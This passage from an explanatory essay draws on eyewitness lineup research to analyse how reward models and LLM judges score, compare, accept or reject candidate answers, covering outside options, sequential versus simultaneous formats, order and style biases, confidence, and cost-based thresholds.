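Here R_i is the score of answer i, and the 1 stands for the outside option, since e^0 = 1. With a single answer, the first formula becomes the sigmoid of its score. Dividing P(i) by P(none) and taking the logarithm gives

R_i = log[P(i) / P(none)].

The score is therefore the log-odds of choosing the answer over rejecting everything. At 0, the labeller is as likely to choose the answer as to choose "none". At 1, the answer is about 2.7 times as likely as "none", and at −2 it is about a seventh as likely.

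Letting labellers reject every answer supplies the zero point that ordinary preference data lack. One of the two reward models compared earlier scored three answers 2.1, 1.4 and 0.3, and the other scored the same answers −3.9, −4.6 and −5.7. If the outside option scores 0, labellers should reject all three answers 7% of the time under the first set of scores and 97% of the time under the second, so a modest number of labels would show which model was right. Because every question has its own outside option, zero also means the same thing on easy and hard questions.

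Developers often balance their training data so that each label is equally common, but doing so here would shift the zero point that separates acceptable answers from unacceptable ones. Suppose labellers reject both answers to 10% of questions, and the developer resamples the data until rejections make up half of it. Every learned score would fall by 2.2, according to Rho and Lee's formula for this error, so an answer with a true score of 2 would appear unacceptable. Rho and Lee recommend keeping the original proportions and treating them as information about the generator. The generator needs more training if labellers reject nearly everything, and the outside option adds little if they reject almost nothing.

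### The test on film reviews

Rho and Lee tested the method on sentiment, using a program in place of human labellers. They trained a small language model, Gemma 3 270M, to write positive film reviews, then gave it text from negative reviews to continue. A sentiment classifier scored each continuation from −1 for clearly negative to 1 for clearly positive. To simulate a labeller choosing between two continuations and "none", which had a score of 0, the program added noise to all three scores and recorded the option with the highest result.

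"Acceptable" in this experiment therefore means "more likely positive than negative". A glowing review that named the wrong director would count as acceptable. The simulated labels were also noisy. By the formula above, two continuations with the worst possible score would both be rejected only 58% of the time. The reward model learned something useful from these labels, but the experiment does not show that it could learn to recognize a subtle error in a calculation or a proof.

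Requiring a score above 0 did not prevent false acceptances when the program selected the best of many responses. With one response per prompt, the reward model gave a positive score to 104 unacceptable responses. When the program chose the best of 32, the number rose to 210, consistent with the earlier calculations on set size.

The 70% reduction that Rho and Lee report came from demanding higher scores. Their program generated 16 responses and stopped if the best one scored above 0.60. Otherwise it generated 16 more and accepted the best of the 32 only if it scored above 0.75. They had set these thresholds using prompts on which the generator rarely produced anything acceptable. The last two rows below follow from the counts in the paper:

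| | Best of 32, accepted above 0 | Up to two rounds of 16, higher thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable winners accepted | 210 of 387 (54%) | 63 of 399 (16%) |
| Acceptable winners accepted | 1,539 of 1,613 (95%) | 1,053 of 1,601 (66%) |
| d' | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| c | −0.9 | +0.3 |

The stricter program accepted 147 fewer unacceptable responses and 486 fewer acceptable ones. It did not get better at telling them apart, so the reduction came from a higher threshold for acceptance, much as it seems to with witnesses. The outside option still helped, because it gave the researchers a scale with a meaningful zero from which to raise that threshold.

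### Why "none" becomes less likely in a larger set

A developer might be tempted to use P(none) directly and accept the best answer whenever "none" has a probability below one half. That rule fails in large sets. Take three answers with scores of −1, −1.5 and −2, all of them unacceptable:

P(none) = 1 / (1 + 0.37 + 0.22 + 0.14) = 0.58

The program would correctly reject this set. Now take eight answers that each score −1:

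P(none) = 1 / (1 + 8 × 0.37) = 0.25

The program would accept one of these, although none is better than the best answer in the first set. If each answer scores −1, three answers are enough to bring P(none) below one half.

The formula gives each new answer an independent chance to appeal to the labeller through random noise. Eight bad answers therefore have a good chance that at least one of them will seem acceptable. This is a prediction about what a noisy labeller would do, not a measure of whether any answer is good enough. A rule that accepts the best answer only if its own score is above 0 avoids the problem, because adding more bad answers with correct scores cannot lift the best one above zero. In the set of eight, each answer has a probability of 0.09, so "none" remains more likely than any one of them. (Errors in the scores are another matter, as the film reviews show.)

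Answers that share a mistake also break the assumption of independent noise, and Rho and Lee acknowledge that related answers would need a more complicated model.

In the experiments on lineup size described earlier, witnesses' wrong picks rose about as much as the formula predicts when lineups grew from six faces to nine, but hardly at all from three to six. A developer who trains on sets of different sizes should check whether "none" answers become rarer at the predicted rate as sets grow. If they don't, set size will distort the scores.

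### The "neither" labels that developers discarded

Labels of this kind already exist. According to Rho and Lee, annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference, a 2024 dataset for training reward models, could mark a pair of responses "neither response is valid". The dataset's creators excluded those pairs before training.

Excluding pairs in which a person rejected both responses makes sense if the only aim is to learn which response is better, since that person has not expressed a preference. But it also removes the examples in which the better response was still not good enough, so a reward model trained on the remaining pairs gets no direct evidence of how good a response must be to be acceptable.

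A developer who collects new data can keep both kinds of information by asking which response in each pair is better and whether the better one is acceptable. Where correctness matters, the judgement of acceptability should come from an answer key, a hidden test or an expert with time to check. Otherwise the zero point will mark what labellers were willing to accept, and a persuasive wrong answer could score well above it.

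## Showing candidates together or one at a time

A witness who is free to reject a lineup can still compare six photographs and settle for the closest match. In 1985 the psychologists Lindsay and Wells proposed the sequential lineup to make this harder. The witness sees one photograph at a time and says yes or no to each before seeing the next, and only the first yes counts. The traditional format, which shows every photograph at once, is called a simultaneous lineup.

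Developers can similarly have a model judge score each answer alone, compare two answers, or rank the whole set. Experiments on these formats seem to contradict one another, as the lineup studies did for years.

### How the sequential lineup lost its lead

Lindsay and Wells found far fewer false identifications with the new format and no significant loss of correct ones. Later reviews found that it reduced both. The first row below comes from Wixted and Mickes (2014), in *A Signal-Detection-Based Diagnostic-Feature Model of Eyewitness Identification*, and the second, which covers 2,753 participants, from *Sequential Lineup Presentation*:

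| | Correct, photographs together | Correct, one at a time | False, photographs together | False, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 experiment | 58% | 50% | 43% | 17% |
| Studies pooled in 1999 | 53% | 42% | 45% | 20% |
| Studies pooled in 2011 | 52% | 44% | 28% | 15% |

(The three rows may not count false identifications in exactly the same way.)

The 2011 review by Steblay, Dysart and Wells covered 72 tests with 13,143 witnesses. Its ratio of correct to false identifications did not show whether witnesses who saw candidates one at a time were more accurate or only more cautious. Its averages imply that they were more cautious, with c rising from 0.3 to 0.6, and that d', which measures accuracy, rose from 0.6 to 0.9, though greater caution may account for some of the increase in d'.

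ROC curves compare the formats at many levels of strictness. Wixted and Mickes (2015) note that a National Academy of Sciences committee endorsed them over the ratio in 2014. The 2012 experiments by Mickes and colleagues favoured the simultaneous lineup, and later ROC studies of staged crimes have generally found it as good or better. For a year, researchers in Houston assigned witnesses of real crimes to one format or the other. They concluded that any difference in accuracy probably favoured the simultaneous lineup. They based this on a statistical model of the witnesses' choices and confidence, because nobody could be sure which suspects were guilty.

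Another analysis fitted signal detection models to an older collection of studies, a new experiment and eight recent comparisons. Witnesses tended to be more cautious when they saw faces one at a time, but they were about equally good at telling guilty suspects from innocent ones in both formats. Police who want that caution could get much of it from a simultaneous lineup by acting only on confident identifications.

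Police practice has not followed the newer research. According to a 2013 report, about 30% of US jurisdictions had adopted sequential lineups, as had Canada and the United Kingdom. In a survey with data from 2020, 61% of US agencies still used them. The two figures may come from different kinds of samples, so we cannot tell from them how fast the use of sequential lineups grew.

### What a witness might gain from comparing faces

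Relative judgment had seemed to be the main danger of simultaneous lineups, and Wells's theory does not explain a finding that they work as well as sequential lineups or better. Wixted and Mickes argue that the distinction between absolute and relative judgment explains how willing witnesses are to choose, but not how well they tell guilty people from innocent ones. Instead, they propose diagnostic-feature-detection theory, which holds that seeing the faces together helps witnesses ignore useless information.

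Suppose a witness describes a man in his twenties with short dark hair and a beard, and the police choose a suspect and fillers who all fit that description. The beard is then no evidence of guilt, because an innocent suspect would have one too. A witness who sees a single photograph may still treat the beard as a sign that this is the man. When six bearded men appear side by side, the witness can easily see that the beard doesn't help and concentrate on features that differ, such as the eyes or the jaw.

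An invented example shows how this could raise d'. Let the useful features give a guilty suspect 1.3 more units of evidence on average than an innocent one, with a standard deviation of 1. The shared features add the same average amount for both, but the amount varies from case to case with a standard deviation of 0.75. If the two sources vary independently, their squares add up:

standard deviation of the total = √(1² + 0.75²) = 1.25

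A witness who counts every feature has a d' of 1.3 / 1.25, or 1.04, while one who ignores the shared features has a d' of 1.3. The second witness remembers no more about the culprit but has removed a source of noise.

The unfair lineups described earlier fit this account, since witnesses could not tell from them that the suspect's distinctive mark was useless. It also fits that showups produce a lower ratio of correct to false identifications than simultaneous lineups do, since a witness who sees one suspect alone has nobody to compare him with and must judge him absolutely. However, a single photograph also suggests that the police think they have the right man, which could affect the result. Colloff and Wixted tested the explanations against each other in *Why are lineups better than showups* and concluded that lineups do better because witnesses can compare similar faces, not because fillers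 draw choices away from innocent suspects.

The theory fits the evidence on sequential lineups less well. It predicts that witnesses do worse when they see the faces one at a time, but the analysis that covered the most studies found little or no difference. One possible reason is that witnesses compare each face with the earlier ones they remember, so after two or three bearded men they too may stop treating the beard as evidence. Researchers are still working on the models. *A multi-item signal detection theory model for eyewitness identification* (Yang, Burke and Healy, 2025) offers a new account of how witnesses decide when a lineup includes fillers.

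### Which judge format matches which lineup

Pointwise scoring looks like the sequential lineup's counterpart, since both present one candidate at a time. The match is poor because of what the judge can remember:

| Judge format | What the judge has seen when it assesses a candidate | Nearest human procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, in separate calls | That candidate only | A different witness for each photograph |
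| One at a time in a single conversation | That candidate, the earlier ones and its own verdicts on them | Sequential lineup |
| Pairwise | Two candidates | A lineup of two people |
| Listwise | Every candidate | Simultaneous lineup |

A pointwise judge that scores each answer in a fresh call cannot compare it with the others. This isolates candidates more strictly than any sequential lineup does, and it resembles a series of showups, each with a new witness. The old claims in favor of sequential lineups are therefore not evidence for pointwise scoring. The weak results of showups are not good evidence against it either, because a request to grade one answer need not suggest that the answer is right.

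Whether a judge would benefit from comparison as Wixted and Mickes describe depends on what the candidates have in common. If six solutions set up a problem in the same correct way and differ only in the last step, a judge that is shown them together can focus on that step. But suppose the problem is to count the ways eight people can sit at a round table when rotations don't count as different, and all six solutions count rotations separately and differ only in their arithmetic. A judge that compares them may rate the one with the correct multiplication highly and miss the error in the method.

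Witnesses can safely discount the features that all the faces share, because the police chose the fillers to have those features. Six answers from one generator may instead share an error that makes them all wrong, since nobody chose what they have in common. Comparison could therefore help a judge find the best answer but make it less likely to notice when that answer is bad. This is an inference from the theory, not an experimental result. It is also a reason to give the judge outside evidence, such as a reference answer, which would expose a mistake that all the candidates share.

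### Stopping rules and order effects

Under the rule that Lindsay and Wells introduced, the first yes ends the procedure. Some programs do the same to save money by returning the first answer that the judge accepts. The cost is easy to calculate for judge B from the earlier examples, which accepts 69% of right answers and 22% of wrong ones. If one of six answers is right and stands in position k, the judge reaches it only by rejecting the k − 1 wrong answers before it:

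P(returns the right answer) = 0.78^(k − 1) × 0.69

The table compares this with a program that scores all six answers and returns the strongest one above the same threshold:

| Rule | Right answer comes first | Right answer comes last | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return the strongest answer that passes | 51% | 51% | 51% |
| Return the first answer that passes | 69% | 20% | 40% |

Stopping early does not reduce false acceptances in sets where every answer is wrong. Under either rule, the judge rejects such a set only if all six answers fail, which happens 23% of the time. Stopping early does reduce the average number of answers the judge reads in these sets from 6 to 3.5. A program can stop early with little loss of accuracy if its check almost never passes a wrong answer, as with a thorough set of hidden tests for computer code.

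Sequential presentation does not require this rule. In Britain, witnesses watch video clips of the lineup members one after another, and go through the whole set at least twice before they decide. A developer who shows candidates in turn within one conversation can likewise ask for a verdict on each and a final choice at the end. The judge's standard may still shift along the way, for instance by becoming more lenient when the prompt indicates that only one candidate is left. Placing the same answer first in some runs and last in others would reveal this shift.

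Formats that show several answers together also have order effects. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) ran every pairwise comparison in both orders and combined the results. They left GPT models out of their tests partly because those models strongly favor answers in particular positions.

They also checked whether a third answer could reverse a judge's preference between two others. Llama 3 judges ranked answers A and B alongside C, and then alongside D. When the third answer came last, swapping C for D reversed the order of A and B in 10.5% of cases for the smaller judge and 7.1% for the larger one. When the third answer came first, the figures were 17.0% and 13.5%. An absolute judge would never show such reversals, because the third answer does not change the quality of A or B.

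Pairwise comparisons leave out the third answer, but they may not produce a consistent ranking. The same judges sometimes preferred A to B and B to C but not A to C, in 10.8% of cases for the smaller model and 7.6% for the larger. If such a judge prefers C to A, whichever answer sits out the first round of a three-answer knockout tournament will win it. For example, if A meets B first, A wins and then loses to C.

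Running each pair in both orders doubles the number of calls. A list of six answers has 720 possible orders, but six calls are enough to put every answer in every position once. The developer can then average the rankings and count how often the winner changes.

### Irrelevant features sway comparisons more than scores

Tripathi and colleagues mainly studied what happens when an answer becomes more attractive without becoming better. They used four judge models with publicly available weights, two with 3 billion parameters, one with 70 billion and one with 72 billion. On MT-Bench, a set of conversations with chat models, they recorded which of two responses each judge preferred. They then told another model to rewrite the losing response in a more assertive, wordier or more flattering style while keeping its facts and mistakes unchanged.

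After the rewriting, the judges switched to the response that had previously lost in about 35% of cases when they compared the two directly. When they scored each response separately, the preference implied by their scores switched in only about 9% of cases. The large judges were no more resistant than the small ones.

A judge that gave every response the same score would never switch, so a low rate of switching does not always mean that a judge is good. For another test, which addresses this concern, the researchers wrote instructions with three formatting rules each, such as a required number of paragraphs, so that a program could check whether a response obeyed them. When both responses obeyed every rule and differed only in style, the correct verdict was a tie. Scoring the responses separately produced a tie 85 to 93% of the time, while comparing them directly produced one only 2 to 7%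 of the time, even though the prompt allowed ties.

The researchers then paired a plain response that obeyed all the rules with an assertive one that broke some of them. When the judges compared the two directly, they were much less accurate if the assertive response broke only one or two rules. When they scored each response separately, they identified the better one about as reliably as before, so their scores were not stable merely because they ignored quality. The study tested only fairly old models, on a task in which a judge can check each rule by reading a single response.

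Lineups show a similar difference. *Sequential Lineup Presentation* cites a 1991 study in which the researchers biased some lineups through the instructions, the suspect's clothing or the choice of fillers. The bias raised false positives from 45% to 66% when witnesses saw the photographs together and from 20% to 26% when they saw them one at a time. Part of the gap could arise because witnesses use a stricter criterion when they see photographs one at a time, but on the z scale used for d', the increase is still 0.54 for photographs shown together and 0.20 for those shown one at a time. Showing candidates together seems to strengthen a cue that makes one of them stand out.

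Scoring answers separately does not protect a judge from every kind of persuasion. In the experiments by Cai and colleagues, plausible explanations misled judges even though they saw one answer at a time. Persuasive wording had no further effect, consistent with the small effect of style on separate scores here.

### Comparisons recover differences that scores hide

Ties keep a pointwise judge from choosing between candidates based on irrelevant differences, but they also hide real ones. Landesberg asked GPT-5 to score chat responses from 0 to 100, but the model used only about 20 different values. Among four responses to the same prompt, two or more almost always tied for the top score, so the program had to pick one of them at random.

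Landesberg then gave the same model 7,000 pairs of responses and asked directly which was better:

| | Separate scores | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that tied | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Share of the possible improvement over a random pick | 21.1% | 61.2% |

In 3,662 pairs, the scores tied although the reference ratings favoured one response. The direct comparison named a winner in nearly all of these and was right 78.5% of the time. Its accuracy rose from 66% where the responses were close in quality to 94% where they were far apart. The judge had evidently been able to see many differences that its scores did not record. (The 7,000 pairs include 500 in which one response was deliberately bad, which makes both methods look better than they would on closely matched responses.)

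The advantage did not always hold for choices among four responses. In a smaller test, Landesberg had models compare all six possible pairs for each prompt and counted the wins. On 100 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini achieved 12% of the possible improvement this way and 26% with separate scores. On 40 prompts, GPT-5 achieved 69% and 80%, respectively. Comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens. The exact gaps are uncertain with so few prompts, but a method that works for pairs may not work for larger sets.

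A finer rating scale can reduce ties without showing the judge any rivals. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* tested judges on 5,000 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. Llama 3 70B gave the two responses the same score about 42% of the time on a scale from 1 to 5, and about 27% of the time on a scale from 1 to 10. The scores were also unstable. Over ten runs, even the most consistent judges gave their most common score only 70 to 80% of the time.

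A model's ratings can be made finer by averaging the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. If it assigns a probability of 0.6 to an 8 and 0.4 to a 9, the score is 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 9 = 8.4, whereas an ordinary run would print either 8 or 9. The same input always produces the same score. Across a range of tests, this method picked the better response at least as often as ordinary ratings for most judges, with gains of up to five percentage points. It failed for a judge that did not follow the new prompt, and some commercial models do not provide the probabilities it needs. Averaging several ordinary scores is a slower substitute.

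### Ranking models when most pairs are equally right or wrong

Pairwise judging looks better still when the aim is to rank models. In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) had 10 to 27 models answer each of five benchmarks with known answers, after removing the answer options from the multiple-choice questions. A judge without access to the correct answers then compared two models' answers to the same question and picked the one it rated more trustworthy. A Bradley-Terry calculation, which also underlies reward models, turned these choices into one score per model.

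On four of the benchmarks, the resulting ranking closely matched the ranking by accuracy, with 6 to 9% of model pairs ordered differently. Yet in almost 60% of the comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong, so the choice could not have depended on which one was correct.

The fifth benchmark, SimpleQA, consists of factual questions, only 4.9% of which the judge, gpt-oss-20b, could answer. It put 20% of model pairs in the wrong order when it compared answers, and 38% when it graded each answer as correct or incorrect. A much stronger judge, o3, ranked the models slightly better by grading than by comparing. Comparison was therefore most useful when the judge knew least, although one of the four weak judges that Remeli and Hardt tried was an exception.

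A weak judge can rank models well because a slight preference for the stronger model's answers adds up over many questions. If a judge prefers the stronger model's answer only 55% of the time, any one verdict is little better than a coin toss. Over 500 questions, though, the stronger model has about a 99% chance of winning more comparisons than it loses.

Pairs of answers that were both right or both wrong still helped rank the models. When Remeli and Hardt used only those pairs, they put 16% of pairs of models in the wrong order, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They traced part of this accuracy to a fault they call echo, in which a model keeps writing after its final answer and repeats itself. Weaker models do this more often, and judges penalize it.

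To confirm that echo affected the verdicts, the researchers added repeated text to one answer in each of 500 pairs. The judge had originally preferred answer A 65% of the time. That share fell to 29% when A contained the repetition and rose to 81% when B did. The effect largely disappeared when exactly one of the two answers was right.

Echo is a useful clue for ranking models, because tidier models also tend to be more accurate. But the same preference leads a program that has to return an answer to a user to pick the tidier of two wrong answers. Remeli and Hardt acknowledge that the method still ranks models when every one of them fails a task, so the top score does not show that the best model is any good.

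### Why the results do not conflict

The three studies ask the judge to do different jobs, and the same verdict can be good enough for one of them and useless for another:

| Job | What has to be right | If every answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking models | The average preference over many questions | The ranking may still be right |
| Picking the better answer | The order of the answers to one question | Any pick is wrong |
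| Accepting an answer | The answer's quality against a fixed standard | The judge should reject them all |

A direct comparison magnifies small differences between two answers. This helped in Landesberg's pairs, where one response was usually better and the scores were too coarse to show it. It did harm in the tests by Tripathi and colleagues, who had deliberately added an irrelevant difference. In the model rankings, irrelevant preferences partly cancelled out, and some happened to favour the stronger models.

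None of these results shows that a judge can use comparisons to decide whether an answer is acceptable. Scoring each answer separately at least measures it against a standard. A developer who needs to both choose the best answer and reject unacceptable ones has reason to use a different format for each task.

### Comparing first, then checking the winner

In a two-stage procedure, the judge first compares the candidates in more than one order, and the program keeps the winner. In a fresh call, the judge then sees only the question, the winning answer and any reference material, and decides whether the answer is correct. The prompt should not mention that the answer has already beaten others, since that would be a hint to accept it. If the answer fails, the program returns nothing. The MaxProof tournament that returned a proof worth 0 marks had no such final check.

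This procedure matches the simple threshold rule for lineups described earlier, which Wixted and Mickes discuss as "Best Above Criterion". Witnesses may decide this way in their heads, but nobody knows whether they do. A developer can make a model judge follow the procedure.

Four rates determine how well the procedure works. Let p be the share of sets that contain a right answer, and q the chance that the comparison puts a right answer first in such a set. Let h be the chance that the check accepts a right winner, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. Then

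P(returns a right answer) = p × q × h

P(returns a wrong answer) = (1 − p × q) × f

Suppose 70% of sets contain a right answer, the comparison finds it 80% of the time, and the check accepts 90% of right winners. The table shows the results for two values of f:

| | No check | Check accepts 20% of wrong winners | Check accepts 40% of wrong winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns a right answer | 56% | 50% | 50% |
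| Returns a wrong answer | 44% | 9% | 18% |
| Returns nothing | 0% | 41% | 32% |
| Share of returned answers that are right | 56% | 85% | 74% |

Better comparison alone would not achieve this. Even if the judge found the right answer in every set that had one, a program without a check would still return a wrong answer from the 30% of sets that have none.

A careless test could miss the difference between the last two columns. Because selection favours convincing wrong answers, a check that accepts 20% of wrong answers in general may accept 40% of the wrong answers that win the comparison. The developer therefore has to measure f on the answers that reach the second stage. For the reasons given earlier, the check should also draw on evidence that the comparison did not use, and it may work better if it is not given the candidate's reasoning.

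A program that tries the runner-up whenever the winner fails the check loses part of the protection. If the check has a 20% chance of accepting each wrong answer, independently of the others, then trying up to three answers when all the candidates are wrong raises the chance of accepting one from 20% to 49%. Stopping after the winner misses some right answers that came second, and the number missed depends on q.

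Landesberg tested a related method, which rescores only the two best candidates. In a simulation based on 500 prompts with four responses each, the program scored every response once. If the top score was not clearly ahead, it scored the top two responses again, up to a limit. This picked the best response for 51.0% of prompts, compared with 48.4% after a single round of scoring. Scoring every response five times did only slightly better, at 51.4%, and needed 20 calls per prompt instead of 7.7.

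That experiment supports spending extra effort on the finalists, but it can't be used to estimate f because the program always returned one of them. A direct test would run the two-stage procedure and a single listwise prompt that allows "none of these" on the matched sets with and without a right answer. The developer would give each method a similar number of calls and compare how many right and wrong answers it returns. If the two-stage procedure returns fewer wrong answers only because it rejects more answers overall, both right and wrong, a stricter "none" prompt would be a simpler way to get the same result.

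## Deciding when to trust a choice

The check at the end of a two-stage procedure will still pass some wrong answers, so a developer has to decide how far to trust the answers it accepts. Police and juries face a similar decision when a witness picks the suspect, and they often go by how certain the witness sounds. Psychologists have come to think that this certainty is informative if the police record it at the right moment, though many courts now tell juries to ignore it.

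### Why police should record confidence at once

When Jennifer Thompson first picked Ronald Cotton's photograph as her attacker's, she hesitated for nearly five minutes and then said, "I think this is the guy." By the trial, she was certain. Wixted and Wells (2017) report in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy* that her confidence grew after the police confirmed her choice. In 2000 Thompson wrote that she had been completely sure from the start, so she had also forgotten her doubts.

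Experiments produce the same effect. Researchers let witnesses make a mistaken identification, tell some of them "Good, you identified the suspect", and ask everyone how confident they were when they chose. The comment raises their average reported confidence by about one standard deviation. Witnesses who deny that it influenced them show the effect as strongly as those who admit it. The comment affects correct witnesses less, so it narrows the gap in confidence between correct and mistaken witnesses.

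As soon as a witness chooses someone from a lineup, an officer who does not know which person is the suspect should ask how confident the witness is. The Association for Psychological Science's *Justice Department Turns to Psychological Science to Improve Eyewitness Testimony* describes a US Justice Department memo that adopts this advice.

### How often confident witnesses are right

Wixted and Wells combined 15 experiments that used fair lineups and asked about confidence within five minutes. Among witnesses who picked the suspect, those who reported 90 to 100% confidence were right 97.1% of the time on average, compared with 63.7% for those who reported 0 to 20%. In most of the experiments, the culprit was in about half of the lineups, so guessing would have been right about 50% of the time.

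The 97.1% excludes witnesses who picked fillers, because the police already know those choices are wrong. That makes it too high a benchmark for a model judge, whose candidates include no known fillers. In one experiment, 85% of the most confident choices were right when filler picks counted as errors. In a six-person lineup, about a sixth of the wrong picks would fall on an innocent suspect. Excluding the filler picks leaves 85 right choices for every 2.5 wrong ones, so 97% are right.

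The result depends on fair lineups. In the experiment by Colloff and colleagues on distinctive marks, the most confident identifications were right about 86% of the time with fair lineups and 66% with unfair ones. In another experiment, where the innocent suspect was a slightly altered photograph of the culprit, the most confident identifications were right about 70% of the time. This second experiment is closer to best-of-N selection, which also presents the judge with the most convincing wrong candidate from a large collection. When witnesses rejected the lineup, their confidence was a much weaker guide to whether they were right.

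Later critics asked whether confident witnesses are still reliable after a poor view of the crime. In *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field*, Wixted and Mickes (2025) examined an experiment in which 6,230 people saw the culprit from simulated distances of 10 to 210 feet. Highly confident identifications of the suspect were right about 97% of the time overall and 89% at the longest distance. In a different experiment, the figure fell to 63% at 20 metres. Both 89% and 63% are below the 95% standard that the original claim implies, according to *Using live-action 360-degree video to assess the impact of exposure duration*.

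The 89% comes from 33 identifications and the 63% from 19. Wixted and Mickes reply that witnesses with a poor view are rarely confident. That limits how many confident errors such witnesses make, but it does little to help a suspect identified by a confident witness who saw the culprit from far away.

Real cases provide indirect support. In the Houston field study, witnesses picked the suspect with high confidence 72 times and a filler 17 times. Each lineup had five fillers, so if the lineups were fair, about three of the 72 suspects were innocent and 96% of those suspect identifications were right. Critics suspected that innocent suspects in Houston stood out from the fillers. Wixted and Mickes refitted their statistical model to allow for this and found no sign of it, although 348 lineups may be too few to reveal a modest bias. In the police records of showups analyzed in *Predicting accuracy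 in eyewitness showups*, however, identifications made with moderate confidence had about as much supporting evidence as those made with high confidence.

### What a judge's confidence can show

A developer can estimate a model judge's confidence by asking the model to state it, by reading the probabilities it assigns to possible verdicts, or by running it several times. Rao and Callison-Burch tested the second method on two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider. These classifiers return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no explanation.

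The models rated texts from seven collections, including essays and conversations, on ordered levels, and the researchers compared these ratings with human ones. A useful confidence score should be higher for correct ratings than for incorrect ones. On six of the collections, a randomly chosen correct rating had higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one 57 to 70% of the time for Jev and 60 to 78% of the time for the Decider. On the seventh, a set of essays by language learners, the figures were 49 and 52%, so neither model's confidence was informative. A developer could use these scores to decide which verdicts to check first, but many errors would have high confidence.

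Repeating the same call is a weaker test, because a judge with a stable misconception will repeat it in every run. The Decider gave identical verdicts and probabilities when the researchers sent it the same items twice, minutes apart, but its ratings matched the human ratings only 41 to 70% of the time, depending on the collection.

Changing an irrelevant detail between runs reveals more than an identical rerun. In Doug Turnbull's furniture test, the choices that stayed the same when the two products swapped places were more reliable. Swapping them exposes preferences that depend on position.

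None of these tests measured confidence separately on sets in which every answer was wrong. Consistent success when a right answer is available doesn't guarantee that a model will reject such a set. In Kim and Jung's experiment, models that had answered a question correctly in every run still sometimes picked a wrong option after the correct one was removed.

A developer can test this with the matched sets described earlier. The developer records the judge's confidence in each choice, groups the choices into confidence bands, and counts how many in each band come from sets with no correct answer. If these sets are as common in the top band as in the others, the developer cannot use the confidence score to detect them.

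### Why a wide margin proves little

The gap between the best and second-best scores can also mislead as a measure of confidence, because it can be small when the top answer is right and large when it is wrong. If a reward model scores two right answers 2.1 and 2.0, the gap is 0.1, and under the Bradley-Terry formula a labeller would prefer the winner to the runner-up only 52% of the time. In another set, a plausible wrong answer scores 0.2 and the best of five broken answers scores −2.8. The gap is now 3.0, and a labeller would prefer the winner 95% of the time.

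Both probabilities can be accurate, because they measure which answer is better, not whether either is right. A program that required a wide margin would reject the first set and accept the second. It would also tend to reject answers to easy questions, where several candidates are right and score about the same. If the dud effect seen in witnesses also occurs in models, weak rivals can also inflate a judge's stated confidence.

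A narrow margin is still a useful sign that the judge may have put the top two answers in the wrong order. Landesberg's program scored the finalists again when the margin was narrow.

### How the share of all-wrong sets changes the result

Even a well-tested judge becomes less trustworthy when more of its sets contain no right answer. Consider a judge with two settings:

| | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|
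| Right answer present: picks it | 70% | 60% |
| Right answer present: picks a wrong one | 20% | 8% |
| Right answer present: rejects the set | 10% | 32% |
| All answers wrong: accepts one | 60% | 20% |

Let w be the share of sets that are all wrong. If the judge picks a right answer at rate a and a wrong one at rate b when a right answer is present, and accepts something from all-wrong sets at rate f, then

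share of accepted answers that are right = (1 − w)a / [(1 − w)(a + b) + wf].

For every 100 sets, the two settings give these results:

| | Lenient, 10 sets all wrong | Strict, 10 sets all wrong | Lenient, 50 sets all wrong | Strict, 50 sets all wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers returned | 63 | 54 | 35 | 30 |
| Wrong answers returned | 24 | 9 | 40 | 14 |
| Nothing returned | 13 | 37 | 25 | 56 |
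| Share of returned answers that are right | 72% | 85% | 47% | 68% |

The judge behaves the same way on each kind of set in the first and third columns, but an accepted answer is probably right in the first and probably wrong in the third. A developer who measured 72% on easy questions and then moved the judge to hard ones would get no warning from the judge.

The reliability of a witness's choice depends on the base rate in the same way. Using data from one experiment, Wixted and Wells calculated that if only 35% of suspects were guilty, a highly confident identification would still be right about 90% of the time, while a low-confidence one would be right 63% of the time.

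### Setting the threshold from the costs

The strict setting is more reliable in both cases, but it loses right answers. When every candidate is wrong in ten of 100 sets, it withholds 24 answers that the lenient setting would have returned, nine right and 15 wrong. When every candidate is wrong in 50 of the sets, it withholds 31, five right and 26 wrong.

With ten sets that contain only wrong answers, the strict setting is better unless losing a right answer is more than about 1.6 times as bad as returning a wrong one. With 50 such sets, the threshold is 5.2 times.

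The developer can also ask whether an answer is worth returning at all. Let V be the benefit of returning a right answer and W the harm of returning a wrong one, each compared with returning nothing. An answer that is right with probability p is worth returning on average if

pV > (1 − p)W, or p > W / (V + W).

If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good, p must exceed 80%. The strict judge meets that standard when a tenth of sets contain only wrong answers, since its 54 right answers outweigh its nine wrong ones. It falls short when half of sets contain only wrong answers, since 30 right answers do not outweigh 14 wrong ones. In that case, the developer would do better to return nothing or to find a stricter setting that raises p above 80%.

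To apply this rule to individual answers, a developer has to know how often answers with a given score are right. Rao and Callison-Burch cite a 2025 method called *Trust or Escalate*, which uses labelled examples to set a threshold that guarantees a chosen level of agreement with people. The guarantee depends on later cases resembling the labelled ones.

A threshold for trusting a judge's choices could be nearly useless for one model's answers if it was chosen using another's. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), Mistral Large graded two models' answers to biology questions. It accepted right answers 38 percentage points more often than wrong ones when Qwen 2.5 7B had written them, but only 9 points more often when Gemma 3 12B had.

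Fiedler also examines a correction that recovers the true share of right answers from the share a judge accepts. The same algebra can estimate how many sets contain a right answer. The lenient judge accepts something from 90% of sets with a right answer and 60% of those without. If it accepts something from 78% of sets in use, then

share of sets with a right answer = (0.78 − 0.60) / (0.90 − 0.60) = 60%.

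The estimate is fragile because its denominator is small. If the judge actually accepts 65% of all-wrong sets, the correct figure is 52%. A developer should therefore check the estimate by labelling a sample of recent sets.

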